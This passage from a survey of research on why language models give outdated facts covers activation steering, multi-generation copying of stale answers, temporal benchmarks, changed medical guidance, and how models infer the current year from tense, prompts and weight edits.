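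Hossain and colleagues also tried a cruder edit. For each type of office, they subtracted the hidden state without the cue from the hidden state with it and averaged the differences over many conflict cases. This average is a single direction in the space of hidden states, and they added a multiple of it while the model processed the undated question. As a control, they added a random direction of the same size. The table shows how often each method made the model prefer the newer name in conflict cases.

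| Model | "In [year]:" | Patch at best layer | Averaged direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

The averaged direction flipped 29–62% of the conflicts and a random push flipped 18–31%, but most of the difference comes from the two Qwen models. The gap is 5 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama. The flips from random pushes are also more evidence that many of the conflicts are near-ties.

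Adding a direction can show that it is able to affect the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. In a related experiment, Elbadry and colleagues found that adding a direction lowered the score of the outdated name, while removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and fewer than 10% from Mistral and Llama-3.1. The location is also uncertain, because Hossain and colleagues' direction worked at least as well when they added it near the bottom of the network, where patching had almost no effect.

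I'd rely most on the simplest result, that adding a date to the prompt can reverse the model's preference without changing its weights. In those cases, the model had some information about the newer holder but ranked the older one first. In experiments on the model's internals, changing one hidden state was often enough to reverse the ranking.

None of this helps a user identify which answers to distrust. Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier to detect conflicts from the model's hidden state for the undated question. Given one conflict case and one other case, it scored the conflict higher 47% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

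### Whether more text about the past causes the preference

A model's preference for the old fact over the new one is a case of crowding out only if the amount of older text causes it. Hossain and colleagues could not count mentions in the training data of their four models because that data was not public. They only compared models of different sizes and families.

The timing of the conflicts fits the hypothesis. In the three larger models, the conflict rate is highest for handovers in 2020 and 2021 and lower for earlier and later ones. If the handover was much earlier, people have had time to write a lot about the newer holder. If it was very late, the model may not have learned the newer name. Llama, which has a fairly late cutoff, also has a substantial rate for 2022 to 2024. But the offices that changed hands in those years may differ in other ways, such as how well known they are. Heads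 of state have the highest conflict rates of any office, from 6.6% to 23.5% before filtering, though there are only 183 such records.

The four models rarely have conflicts over the same facts. Of the 1,287 records with a conflict in at least one model, only six had one in all four. This is hard to explain by frequency alone, because facts that are common in one web corpus tend to be common in others, so we'd expect more overlap.

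Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared 38. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign that conflicts depend more on how recent a model's training data is than on its family. However, Mistral and Llama also had more conflicts to share. If conflicts fell on records at random, Mistral and Llama would share about 39 and the Qwen models about 8. Both pairs shared about five times that many, so the comparison isn't evidence that recency matters more than family. It does suggest that some facts are more prone to conflict than others.

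Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, came closer to measuring exposure. They collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its conclusion. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but the 2019 update found that they may help. The researchers searched OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, for the titles of Cochrane reviews and found that older reviews appeared more often.

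Eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions, with the OLMo model lowest at 32.0%. Random guessing would pick that verdict about a third of the time, because there were only three options (supported, refuted and not enough information). We also can't tell from a mention of a review's title which verdict the surrounding text supports. The study is therefore weak evidence that older text leads models to give old findings instead of newer ones.

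A direct test would need a model with an open training set. For each handover from A to B, researchers would count how many passages present A as the current holder and how many present B. They could then check whether the ratio of these counts predicts the model's preference, using only facts where B appears often enough for the model to have learned it. This is feasible because Elbadry and colleagues have already counted dated mentions of facts in Dolma for another purpose.

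Counting exact text matches misses passages that express the same fact in different words. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing eight models that share a design and training recipe but learned from web pages collected in different years, from 2017 to 2024. It measures how much the probability of a fixed question and answer varies between the models. Researchers could use the same models to test whether each year's text favors A or B. If the 2024 model gave B the higher probability, but an otherwise similar model trained on all eight years gave A the higher probability, the older text would be the likely cause.

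Even good counts would show only a correlation, so the test also needs an experiment that changes the ratio, as Tong and colleagues did for pairs of invented people. Replacing each pair with a predecessor and a successor would test the hypothesis about outdated facts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) offers a useful control. They continued training a model on text that included contradictory biographies of 1,000 people, and trained a comparison model on the same text with one biography from each pair removed.

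### How outdated answers pass from one model to the next

When a model writes an outdated answer into a new text, a later model may learn that answer. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured how outdated facts accumulate this way.

Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained a small language model with 125 million parameters on sentences such as "X lives in Y." Le trained each later generation on a new corpus that combined fresh text stating where people lived at that time with text generated by the previous model. Between generations, each person moved to another city with a fixed probability of 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40%. Fresh text made up 10, 30 or 50% of the corpus.

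In "restart" lineages, training for every generation began from the same original pretrained weights, which contained nothing about the invented people. In "inherit" lineages, it continued from the previous generation's weights. The table shows the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. An outdated answer names a city where the person used to live.

| Chance of moving per generation | Restart: right | Restart: outdated | Inherit: right | Inherit: outdated |
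|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

In lineages that received only fresh text, 52% to 55% of answers were right at every rate of change, and at most 3% were outdated. The extra outdated answers therefore come from the copying.

Inheriting weights helps a model keep what it has learned, including facts that are no longer true. When nobody moved, lineages that inherited weights even outperformed those with only fresh text, because each generation added to what it already knew. At the highest rate of change, they still gave more correct answers than the restart lineages, but also more than twice as many outdated ones.

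More fresh text helps, though the raw share of outdated answers may not show it. In the inherit lineages at the 40% rate of change, going from 10% to 50% fresh text raised right answers from 9% to 46%, while outdated answers barely changed, from 20% to 19%. With more fresh text, the model learns more facts, and some of those later become outdated. Among answers that were either right or outdated, the outdated share fell from 69% to 29%.

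Le describes the process with two equations. Let q be the share of facts that the model has right and z the share for which it has an outdated answer. From one generation to the next,

q′ = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) q

z′ = (1 − φ) σ (u q + z)

Here φ is the chance that fresh text supplies the current fact, σ is the chance that a fact survives being copied, and u is the chance that the fact changes. The model's answer is right if fresh text supplies the current fact, or if the model copies a right answer that is still true. Its answer is outdated if fresh text doesn't supply the current fact and the model copies an answer that has just become false or was already false.

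Suppose φ is 0.3 and σ is 0.9. If nothing changes (u = 0), the model settles at 81% right answers and no outdated ones. If u is 0.1, it settles at 69% right and 12% outdated. Even perfect copying (σ = 1) would pass on outdated answers, because it would reproduce them unchanged.

Le estimated φ and σ from restart lineages in which nobody moved, then used them to predict the lineages in which people moved. For people with few or moderate numbers of mentions, the predictions were off by less than 3 percentage points on average. The equations failed for the most frequently mentioned people, because the model forgot so little about them that φ and σ couldn't be distinguished. They also described the inherit lineages poorly, since inherited weights aren't copied through text.

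The experiment doesn't show whether a model gave the old city because older text crowded out the new one or because it never learned the new one. The 1,000 least mentioned people appeared only about once per corpus, so with 30% fresh text, many of their moves never appeared in the training text. Le didn't add dates to the questions, which might have shown whether a model that gave the old city could produce the new one. Real facts are also harder to model than these moves, because they depend on one another and change at uneven rates.

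The share of fresh text may fall as people ask a language model instead of finding things out for themselves. Le explores this with a mathematical model that nobody has yet tested on real users. If finding out takes effort equal to 30% of the value of a right answer, people rely on the language model until its accuracy falls to 70%, at which point asking it is no better than doing the work. When 5% of facts change per generation, fresh text has to supply about 12% of the corpus to hold accuracy at that level, provided the language model reproduces the proportions in its training text. If it always gives the most common answer instead, the required share rises to 32%, because it doesn't give a new fact until most of the statements about it are up to date.

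## Tests that measure how far a model lags behind the world

Hossain and colleagues' filter is unusual in separating conflicts from facts a model lacks. Most tests of how far a model lags behind the world are simpler. They measure its performance on text or questions from a range of dates to find the point where it gets worse.

### Predicting text from later years

This line of work largely began in 2021 with *Mind the Gap*, in which Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues measured how well a model trained on older text predicts newer text. Instead of questions, the test uses words in real documents, such as "Ardern" in a 2018 article about New Zealand's prime minister, who took office in late 2017.

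The score is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Raw perplexity is hard to compare between months, because some months have longer documents. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of text. One learned from everything up to September 2017, and the other from the most recent text up to the end of 2019. Both then predicted the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, which were excluded from training.

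| Text | Share of newer model's text from 2018–19 | Perplexity, newer model | Perplexity, older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6% | 21.1 | 22.5 | 6% |
| Larger news collection | 35% | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 15% | 21.4 | 23.1 | 8% |

The gap widened over the two years. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. The researchers picked out 287 words that were new, or at least five times as common in the test documents as in the training text. The older model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. Its perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document, but 76 the second time if the first was still in the model's context. A model can copy an unfamiliar name from its prompt even if it would have been unlikely to produce that name unprompted.

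The older model was trained on no text from 2018 or 2019, so its extra errors mostly reflect missing information rather than old text crowding out new text. However, to keep the totals equal, the newer model's training data included recent text in place of the oldest, and having less old text might account for some of its advantage.

When testing a finished model, it is hard to know which data is later than its training data. Zhu and colleagues compared how models perform on data from before and after their release in FreshBench, a study of what they call temporal generalization. *LLMLagBench* objects that a release date is only the latest possible training cutoff. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, so the test would treat about four months of data from after the cutoff as "before".

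### Fill-in questions with dates

Dhingra and colleagues tested models' factual knowledge directly with TempLAMA, a dataset of 50,310 fill-in questions about the years 2010 to 2020, built from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for _X_" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus FC for 2019.

The score is F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one:

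F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. "Juventus" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. "Real Madrid" scores 0 for 2019, the same as any other wrong club that shares no words with the correct answer. F1 can also give partial credit to a wrong answer. For example, "Manchester City" scores 0.5 when the correct answer is "Manchester United".

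Dhingra and colleagues designed the dataset around three problems. The first is the averaging described earlier, which leaves a model with little confidence in any answer that was once correct. The second is *forgetting*. A model may not memorise facts that were true only during a period with little text in the training data. The third is poor calibration about time. A model can safely guess that Alaska will have the same capital in twenty years, but it should be much less confident that Alaska will have the same governor.

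To see whether dates would help, they continued training a model called T5 on news from 2010 to 2018, with the same number of articles from each year. One version received no dates. Another received a label such as "year: 2014" before each passage, and a third consisted of nine separate models, one for each year. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the versions with 737 million parameters per model.

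| Training | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Date before each passage | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Dates raised the overall score by only about two points with 11 billion parameters, and not at all with 110 million. No version could predict a fact that changed after 2018. The gain on 2019 and 2020 came from carrying forward facts that had not changed.

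The model trained with dates was also better calibrated. On 86 handwritten questions about the future, it grew less certain over time about things that change often, such as the location of the NBA All-Star Game, but stayed fairly certain about the location of the Space Needle for the first few years. The set is small, and its questions also differ in how many answers are plausible.

The result most relevant to crowding out is that the model without dates did better than the single-year models on answers that stayed true for a long time, and worse on answers that stayed true for less than five years. Every year supplied the same number of articles, so growth in the amount of writing can't explain this. An answer that is true for eight years has more years in which people can write about it.

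A model can evidently also name a well-known successor when the right answer is a predecessor. Dhingra and colleagues list ten questions that the model without dates got wrong and the model with dates got right. In five, the wrong answer came from an earlier time, such as Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, when Jerome Powell held the post. In the other five it came from a later time, such as Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011. Dhingra and colleagues describe these answers as more common or newsworthy. They chose the examples by hand, so the even split is little guide to how often each kind of error occurs.

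TempLAMA's scoring doesn't show whether a model that answers "Yellen" has also learned "Powell". Researchers could test this by asking each question with and without its year, as Hossain and colleagues did with their own records.

### Whether older periods have too little text

Dhingra and colleagues worried that models would forget the distant past because the web contains more recent documents than old ones. This is compatible with crowding out because the two effects concern different questions. The answer to a question about 2004 depends on how much the model has read about 2004, but the answer to an undated question about the present draws on text from every period, and a long period can outweigh a short one even if it has less text per month. If people wrote five sentences a month about A during A's 96 months in office, and ten a month about A's successor B in the four months since,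 A would still have 480 of the 520 sentences, or 92%.

One of their experiments measured the effect of adding older text. They retrained the models on news from 2004 to 2018, instead of 2010 to 2018, and tested them on filling in names and dates in news articles. Without date labels, the score for 2004–09 rose by 6.3 points, while the score for 2010–18 fell by 0.8. With date labels, the changes were +5.2 and −1.0. Date labels should have reduced the loss on later years if it came from confusing one period with another, but they did not. The loss seems more likely to come from learning more facts with a model of the same size. However, a sentence from a news article often contains clues to its period, which makes this test easier than a question without context, such as "Who is the chancellor?"

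### Comparing versions of the same page

A model's stated cutoff is a poor guide to how current it is on a given subject. Its *effective cutoff* is the date that its knowledge of that subject best matches. Cheng and colleagues estimate this from Wikipedia, whose articles exist in many dated versions. They published perplexities for versions of articles on 5,000 popular topics from 2016 to 2023. The date of the version with the lowest perplexity, which is the one the model predicts best, indicates its effective cutoff.

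In an invented example, a model's average loss per token on one article is 2.31 for the January 2020 version, 2.24 for January 2021, 2.27 for January 2022 and 2.33 for January 2023. The perplexities are 10.1, 9.4, 9.7 and 10.3. The lowest is for January 2021, so the effective cutoff for this article is around then, even if the developer collected data until 2023. Cheng and colleagues average over many articles because a single article might have an unusual history of edits.

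Much of the difference between the two dates comes from old copies that remain in new crawls and that duplicate filters miss, since each copy makes the old wording more probable.

Of the tests that don't ask questions, this one comes closest to detecting crowding out, because with open training data researchers can check that the newer version was there. It still works on whole pages. Most of an article's text has nothing to do with who currently holds an office, and a model might predict the 2021 wording best while knowing perfectly well what changed in 2022. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which, as *LLMLagBench* notes, generally restricts it to open models. (Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate a cutoff from verb tense instead.)

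### Questions about recent news

*LLMLagBench* is a set of 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or roughly seven for each week. Anyone who can send a model a prompt can run it. In one question, the model has to name the man a gunman killed outside a Manhattan hotel on December 4, 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare). The benchmark's developers started with about 8,400 machine-written questions and removed any that a model could answer without having read the news, such as one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

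Another language model compares each answer with the correct one and scores it 0, 1 or 2. Its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then goes through the scores in date order and marks where the average drops sharply.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Detected drops | Average score in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 |
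| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 |

Of the 35 models, 22 had more than one drop. *LLMLagBench* calls these *partial cutoffs* and suggests they may correspond to phases of training. For instance, a developer might pretrain a model on text up to early 2023 and then add a smaller amount of newer material.

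The dates cast some doubt on this explanation. Twelve models from nine developers first drop in February 2023, and it's unlikely that so many companies changed training phase at the same point. Perhaps the questions became harder, or the public web data that many developers use became thinner. The questions can't have become impossible, though, because Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 from the beginning of 2021 until late 2024.

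Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. The prompt includes an instruction to write "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of questions before February 2023 and 47% between then and December 2024. If a refusal scores zero, the model averaged about 1.75 on the questions it answered in both periods, so the entire first drop would come from answering less often, either because it knew less or because it was more cautious about recent events.

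Most of these events have no older answer that could crowd out the right one. The question about the shooting victim, for example, had no answer before Thompson was shot. A low score before the cutoff therefore suggests that the model never learned the events, learned them too weakly to recall, or declined to discuss them. *LLMLagBench* is useful for finding where coverage becomes thin, but it can barely detect crowding out.

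The same is true of quiz questions. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open models 8,640 French questions with four answers each, and counted a model as right if it gave the correct answer the highest probability. One question is which former bodybuilder was governor of California from 2003 to 2011, and the options are Reagan, Schwarzenegger, Davis and Rolph.

| Period of the question | Average accuracy |
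|---|---|
| Before the 1950s | 61% |
| 1950s | 58% |
| 1960s and 1970s | 54% |
| 1980s | 49% |
| 1990s | 51% |
| 2000s | 52% |
| 2010s | 49% |
| 2020s | 51% |

Mosolova and Seddah conclude that models do better on older periods. Models do score higher on the distant past, but their accuracy is almost flat for periods from the 1980s onward, and a training cutoff in the 2020s can't explain a low score for 1985. Subject matter probably explains some of the pattern, since questions about recent periods are more often about music, films and celebrities, on which the models generally did poorly. The periods are also approximate, because a language model assigned them and people judged about 80% of a sample to be right.

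### Medical advice that has changed

Medical questions are better suited to detecting crowding out, because many have an old answer and a new one. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 questions of this kind. They counted outdated answers and also scored each model against both the newest verdicts and the previous ones. Six of the eight models matched the previous verdicts better, by 0.2 to 4.8 F1 points. The other two, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, matched the newest verdicts better, by 7.4 and 2.9 points.

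Those differences are hard to interpret because the mix of verdicts also changed. "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 46% of the questions but the new one for only 31%, since later reviews often had more evidence. A model with no medical knowledge could give this answer to every question and score 21 against the old verdicts and 16 against the new ones. That gap is larger than any of the six, so a model can look outdated just because it is cautious.

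Vladika and colleagues also found that models did worse on more recent reviews in their full set of 16,501 questions. Scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before. They put the models' cutoffs at 2023, so the cutoff can't explain the decline from 2017 to 2022. The decline fits their finding that newer reviews appear less often in OLMo's training data, but it would look the same whether newer facts appeared too rarely to learn or older text crowded them out.

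Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found a similar gradual decline with clinical guidelines. They built 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of guidelines that the same organisation issued on the same topic, such as the Korean obesity guidelines of 2018 and 2024. Each question names the guideline and its year. Its options are the new recommendation, the old one, two that appear in neither guideline, and "I don't know".

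| Model | New advice | Old advice | Either invented option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 25% | 14% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 58% | 23% | 15% |

When GPT-5 chose wrong advice, it chose the superseded recommendation about five times as often as the two invented ones combined. We'd expect this if older text were competing with newer text, although a real former recommendation may simply be more plausible than an invented one.

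Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the old recommendation correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, though this version should have been easier if models had absorbed the old advice more thoroughly. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 answered 80% and 78% of the questions about the newer guideline correctly, but only 38% and 27% of those about the older one.

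This is the strongest evidence here against a simple rule that models favour the older answer. It supports Dhingra and colleagues' concern about models forgetting the past, although later training that favours current advice could have the same effect. Crowding out remains possible, because it should mainly affect questions that don't name a year, and every question in this test names one. The models also made little use of the year. For topics with exactly two guidelines, Guan and colleagues presented each recommendation as a statement and asked whether it was correct in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at about the right year in only 4% of cases. In 13%, it accepted the new statement and rejected the old one regardless of the year. It never accepted the old statement and rejected the new one regardless of the year. In most of the remaining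 cases, its answers followed no consistent pattern.

Asking about both the old and new statements across many years is a good way to separate the possible causes of an outdated answer. A model that accepts the new statement when the year is late enough must have learned something about it, so if it gives the old advice when no year is mentioned, the cause isn't simply that it never learned the new advice. A model that accepts only the old statement in every year may never have learned the new one. Guan and colleagues didn't include questions without a year, which are needed to complete the test.

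### When the answer key is out of date

A benchmark can become outdated, just as a model can. TempLAMA's latest answers place Cristiano Ronaldo at Juventus, which he left in 2021. If someone used those answers to grade the undated question "Which club does Cristiano Ronaldo play for?", Juventus would count as correct and his current club as wrong. A newer model could then appear less accurate than an older one because its information is more recent.

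The medical questions carry the same risk. Vladika and colleagues collected their reviews in January 2024. They found more than one review for 1,535 questions, and the verdict had changed at least once for a third of these, so some of the "latest" verdicts have probably changed since. A model trained on the newer reviews will lose points on those questions, and the scoring may even count its answer as outdated if the verdict has changed back to an earlier one.

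Automatic grading can reward outdated answers too. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of George Foreman, who died on March 21, 2025. When asked for the date of his death, a model might reply that he is still alive as of 2025, and the grading model might accept this as reasonable. The grader is given the correct date, but it has its own training cutoff and doesn't always follow the answer key. The developers found that such errors were too rare to hide the tested model's cutoff.

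Putting a year in the question keeps the answer key valid, since Ronaldo will always have played for Juventus in 2019. But the year can also prompt the model to give a newer answer than it otherwise would, so a benchmark with only dated questions will miss many of the errors that users see.

A test can ask undated questions without its answer key going out of date if it looks up the answers in a live database each time it is run. DyKnow, a 2024 benchmark of changing facts by Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, does this with Wikidata. If the question is which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, Wikidata supplies every club he has played for, with start and end dates. The answer counts as current if it names his present club, outdated if it names Juventus or Real Madrid, and wrong if it names Barcelona, where he never played.

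The start dates also help show why a model gave an outdated answer. If the current answer became true after the model's training cutoff, the model is missing the fact. If it became true well before the cutoff, the fact was probably in the training text, and asking again with a date can show whether the model learned it. This works only if the database is right. Wikidata has gaps, and Dhingra and colleagues had to assume when building TempLAMA that a fact with no start date had been true since the beginning of their period. If an editor hasn't yet recorded a change, even a test scored against the live database will mark the newest answer wrong.

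## What year a model takes it to be

A model that treats 2019 as the present may place Cristiano Ronaldo at Juventus, even if its training data covers his later transfers. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated which year a model treats as the present both from the verb tense it uses with a given year and by asking it directly. In base models, the two estimates often differ by several years.

### The year implied by verb tense

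People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2050 there will be", so the verb shows whether the writer places a year in the past. To test a model, van Adrichem and colleagues give it the words "In 1960 there" and measure the probabilities of five next words. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. Present and future share a group because "is" can also refer to the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In every model tested, these five words together had more than 90% of the probability on average.

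They repeat this for each year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050. The *associative current year* is the first year y for which

P(past | y) < P(present or future | y)

This table uses invented probabilities.

| Prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1960 there" | 95% | 2% | past |
| "In 2022 there" | 58% | 37% | past |
| "In 2023 there" | 41% | 54% | present or future |

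The model continues "In 1960 there" with "was", so its present must come after 1960. The first year for which it no longer uses "was" is 2023, so 2023 is its associative current year.

Across 13 base models with training cutoffs between 2020 and 2023, the associative current year differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was a year late for OLMo2-7B. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although OLMo2-7B then didn't switch tense until January 2029.

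When the researchers instead used the method from *Dated Data*, which finds the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best, the average error was 2.71 years. The method was off by only six months for the five models with a September 2020 cutoff, but by about four years for the other eight. The comparison is a little unfair to this method, because old copies of articles do make a model's knowledge of Wikipedia out of date. A model's grammar can be nearly up to date while its knowledge of Wikipedia is years old.

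The year in a prompt acts as a date cue, so older text doesn't pull the prediction towards the past tense. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences that begin "In 2008 there", 98% of them in the past tense, and 200 that begin "In 2023 there", 40% of them in the past tense. The best predictor gives the past tense a probability of 98% after the first phrase and 40% after the second. The 2008 sentences don't affect the 2023 figure, even though there are fifty times as many of them. The figure for a given year depends only on the share of sentences about that year that look back on it, and most people look back on a year only after it has ended.

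OLMo 2's training data supports this explanation. Its pretraining used a large web corpus, then a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and verb tenses in a sample of each and calculated the associative current year that the counts alone would give.

| Source of the estimate | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs directly after "In [year] there" | 2020 | 2024 |
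| Verbs in the same sentence as "in [year]" | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |

The most frequent year in the second-stage data is 2010, but the verbs in the same data switch tense at 2023 or 2024. The second stage moved both models' associative current year forward by two years, even though it was much smaller than the first. Text seen late in training can evidently have more influence than its share of the data would suggest, at least for this pattern. Post-training then barely changed the associative current year.

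The switch also appeared with other wordings, including sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2021." But it depended on an explicit year. When the prompt named an event instead, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even for events in 2026 and 2028. Most sentences that open this way probably describe past events.

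### The year a model states

The *declarative current year* is the year a model gives when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for assistants. They averaged the model's preferred answers to the ten prompts. The figures after ± show how much the answers varied between prompts.

| Training completed | Most frequent year in that stage's data | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B |
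|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, stage 1 | 2008 | 2015 ± 2.3 | 2016 ± 3.7 |
| Pretraining, stage 2 | 2010 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 2016 ± 3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 ± 0.0 | 2023 ± 0.0 |

The base models' answers fall between the most frequent year in the data and the 2023 cutoff, 7 to 12 years before the cutoff. Averaging over periods would produce roughly this result, since "Today, the year is" doesn't specify which day "today" refers to. But the answers are weak evidence that these models take the year to be 2011 or 2016, because the models gave their most likely year a probability of only 4% to 6%, and several of the prompts ask for the opening of a story, which can be set in any year.

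Fine-tuning on dialogues made all ten answers 2023 and raised the probability of the preferred year to between 50% and 60%. The dialogues might teach the model to treat the prompt as a question about the present, or the model might pick up the year from the dialogues themselves. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested both explanations by fine-tuning OLMo2-1B on altered data.

They first removed every dialogue that contained a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the total. The model trained on the rest answered 2021 to every prompt that drew a year from it, with a probability of 19%. A control model trained on the full set answered 2023, with a probability of 48%. Training on dialogues with no years in them was therefore enough to make the answers agree, and it moved the average forward by a decade. The answer 2021 must have come from pretraining or from other clues in the dialogues, such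 as the names of recent products.

Next, they trained eight models on the full set of dialogues, shifting the years in each model's copy by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven models stated exactly the shifted year and one was a year off. The model with the largest shift gave the year as 2223. Hardly any pretraining text can have presented 2223 as the present, so on this question a small set of dialogues overrode what the model had learned in pretraining.

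Models also tend to put their own training cutoff too early. When *LLMLagBench* compared models' answers with their developers' figures, Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 instead of January 2025, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 instead of August 2023.

### The most recent Olympics

A third way to estimate a model's present is to ask for the latest instance of something that recurs. If a model answers that Pyeongchang hosted the most recent Winter Olympics, its facts date from between 2018 and 2021. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested both OLMo 2 models on 18 such facts, including Nobel laureates, the German chancellor and the Chinese zodiac animal of the year. They worded each prompt in three ways and judged the answers by hand.

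The base models named the current instance for 4% of the prompts and a real but older one for 81%. For the other 15%, the answer had never held the title. An answer counted as current if it was right on any day in 2023, so changes late in the year can't explain the low score. The 2022 Nobel laureates, for example, would have passed because the new ones weren't announced until October.

After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and made up an answer to 5%. The share of current answers rose to 25%.

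The second-stage base version of OLMo2-7B switches tense at 2024, states the year as 2016 on average, and mostly names Olympic hosts and prize-winners from before 2023. These results can differ because the model learns to complete each prompt from different text. The prompt "In 2021 there" includes a date, but "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of" does not, and writers could truthfully finish that sentence with Athens in 2005, Beijing in 2009 and London in 2013. Training doesn't penalise a model for using tense as if it were 2023 while giving facts that were current in 2013.

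The disagreement also appears inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the hidden states that controls the verb's tense, located at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. When they copied the value along this direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the verb changed to suit the new year. Copying along a random direction gave the right tense in only 14% of pairs, the ones where the tense wasn't supposed to change. In the early layers, the swap also worked with numbers taken from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is", so those layers seem to track any number that looks like a year.

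They found nothing comparable for the stated year. They disabled small parts of the network, one at a time, while the model answered four versions of the question, and the parts that mattered differed between versions. The most influential position was often the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time.

The recurring-events test can't show whether older text crowded out the newer answers, because the researchers didn't repeat the questions with a date cue.

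In *The Other Mind* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years are, using every year from 1525 to 2524. People judge differences more finely close to their own position, so the researchers took the stretch where a model rated neighbouring years least alike to be near its present. This gave 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

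Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the years affect these estimates, possibly including their digits. 2009 and 2010 differ in two digits, while 2010 and 2011 differ in only one, so a model might rate years around the start of a decade as less alike. Three of the four estimates fall at or next to the start of a decade, so they are weak evidence of where a model places the present.

### Attempts to change the year

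Developers usually tell an assistant the date in its *system prompt*, a text that the model receives before the user's first message and that users often can't see. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's servers supply the date to GPT-5.1 even when a programmer leaves the system prompt empty.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how well this works by writing "The current year is" in the system prompt, followed by each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. A version of OLMo2-1B with ordinary fine-tuning stated the target year in 50.7% of the 351 cases, and a version that had seen this kind of system prompt during fine-tuning did so in 94.6%. The associative current year, the year at which the model's tense switches, matched the target in only 1.4% and 1.7% of cases. Even those matches look like coincidences, because the tense switched somewhere between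 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, so a few targets were bound to match.

They also tried to change the year through training, using the models with shifted dialogues, and by editing the weights directly. For the edits, they used ROME to rewrite the single statement "The current year is ..." and MEMIT to rewrite the links between many years and their tenses. The table shows results for four of their eight target years. Each cell lists the stated year, then the year implied by tense.

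| Target | System prompt | Shifted dialogues | Edit to stated year | Edit to tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
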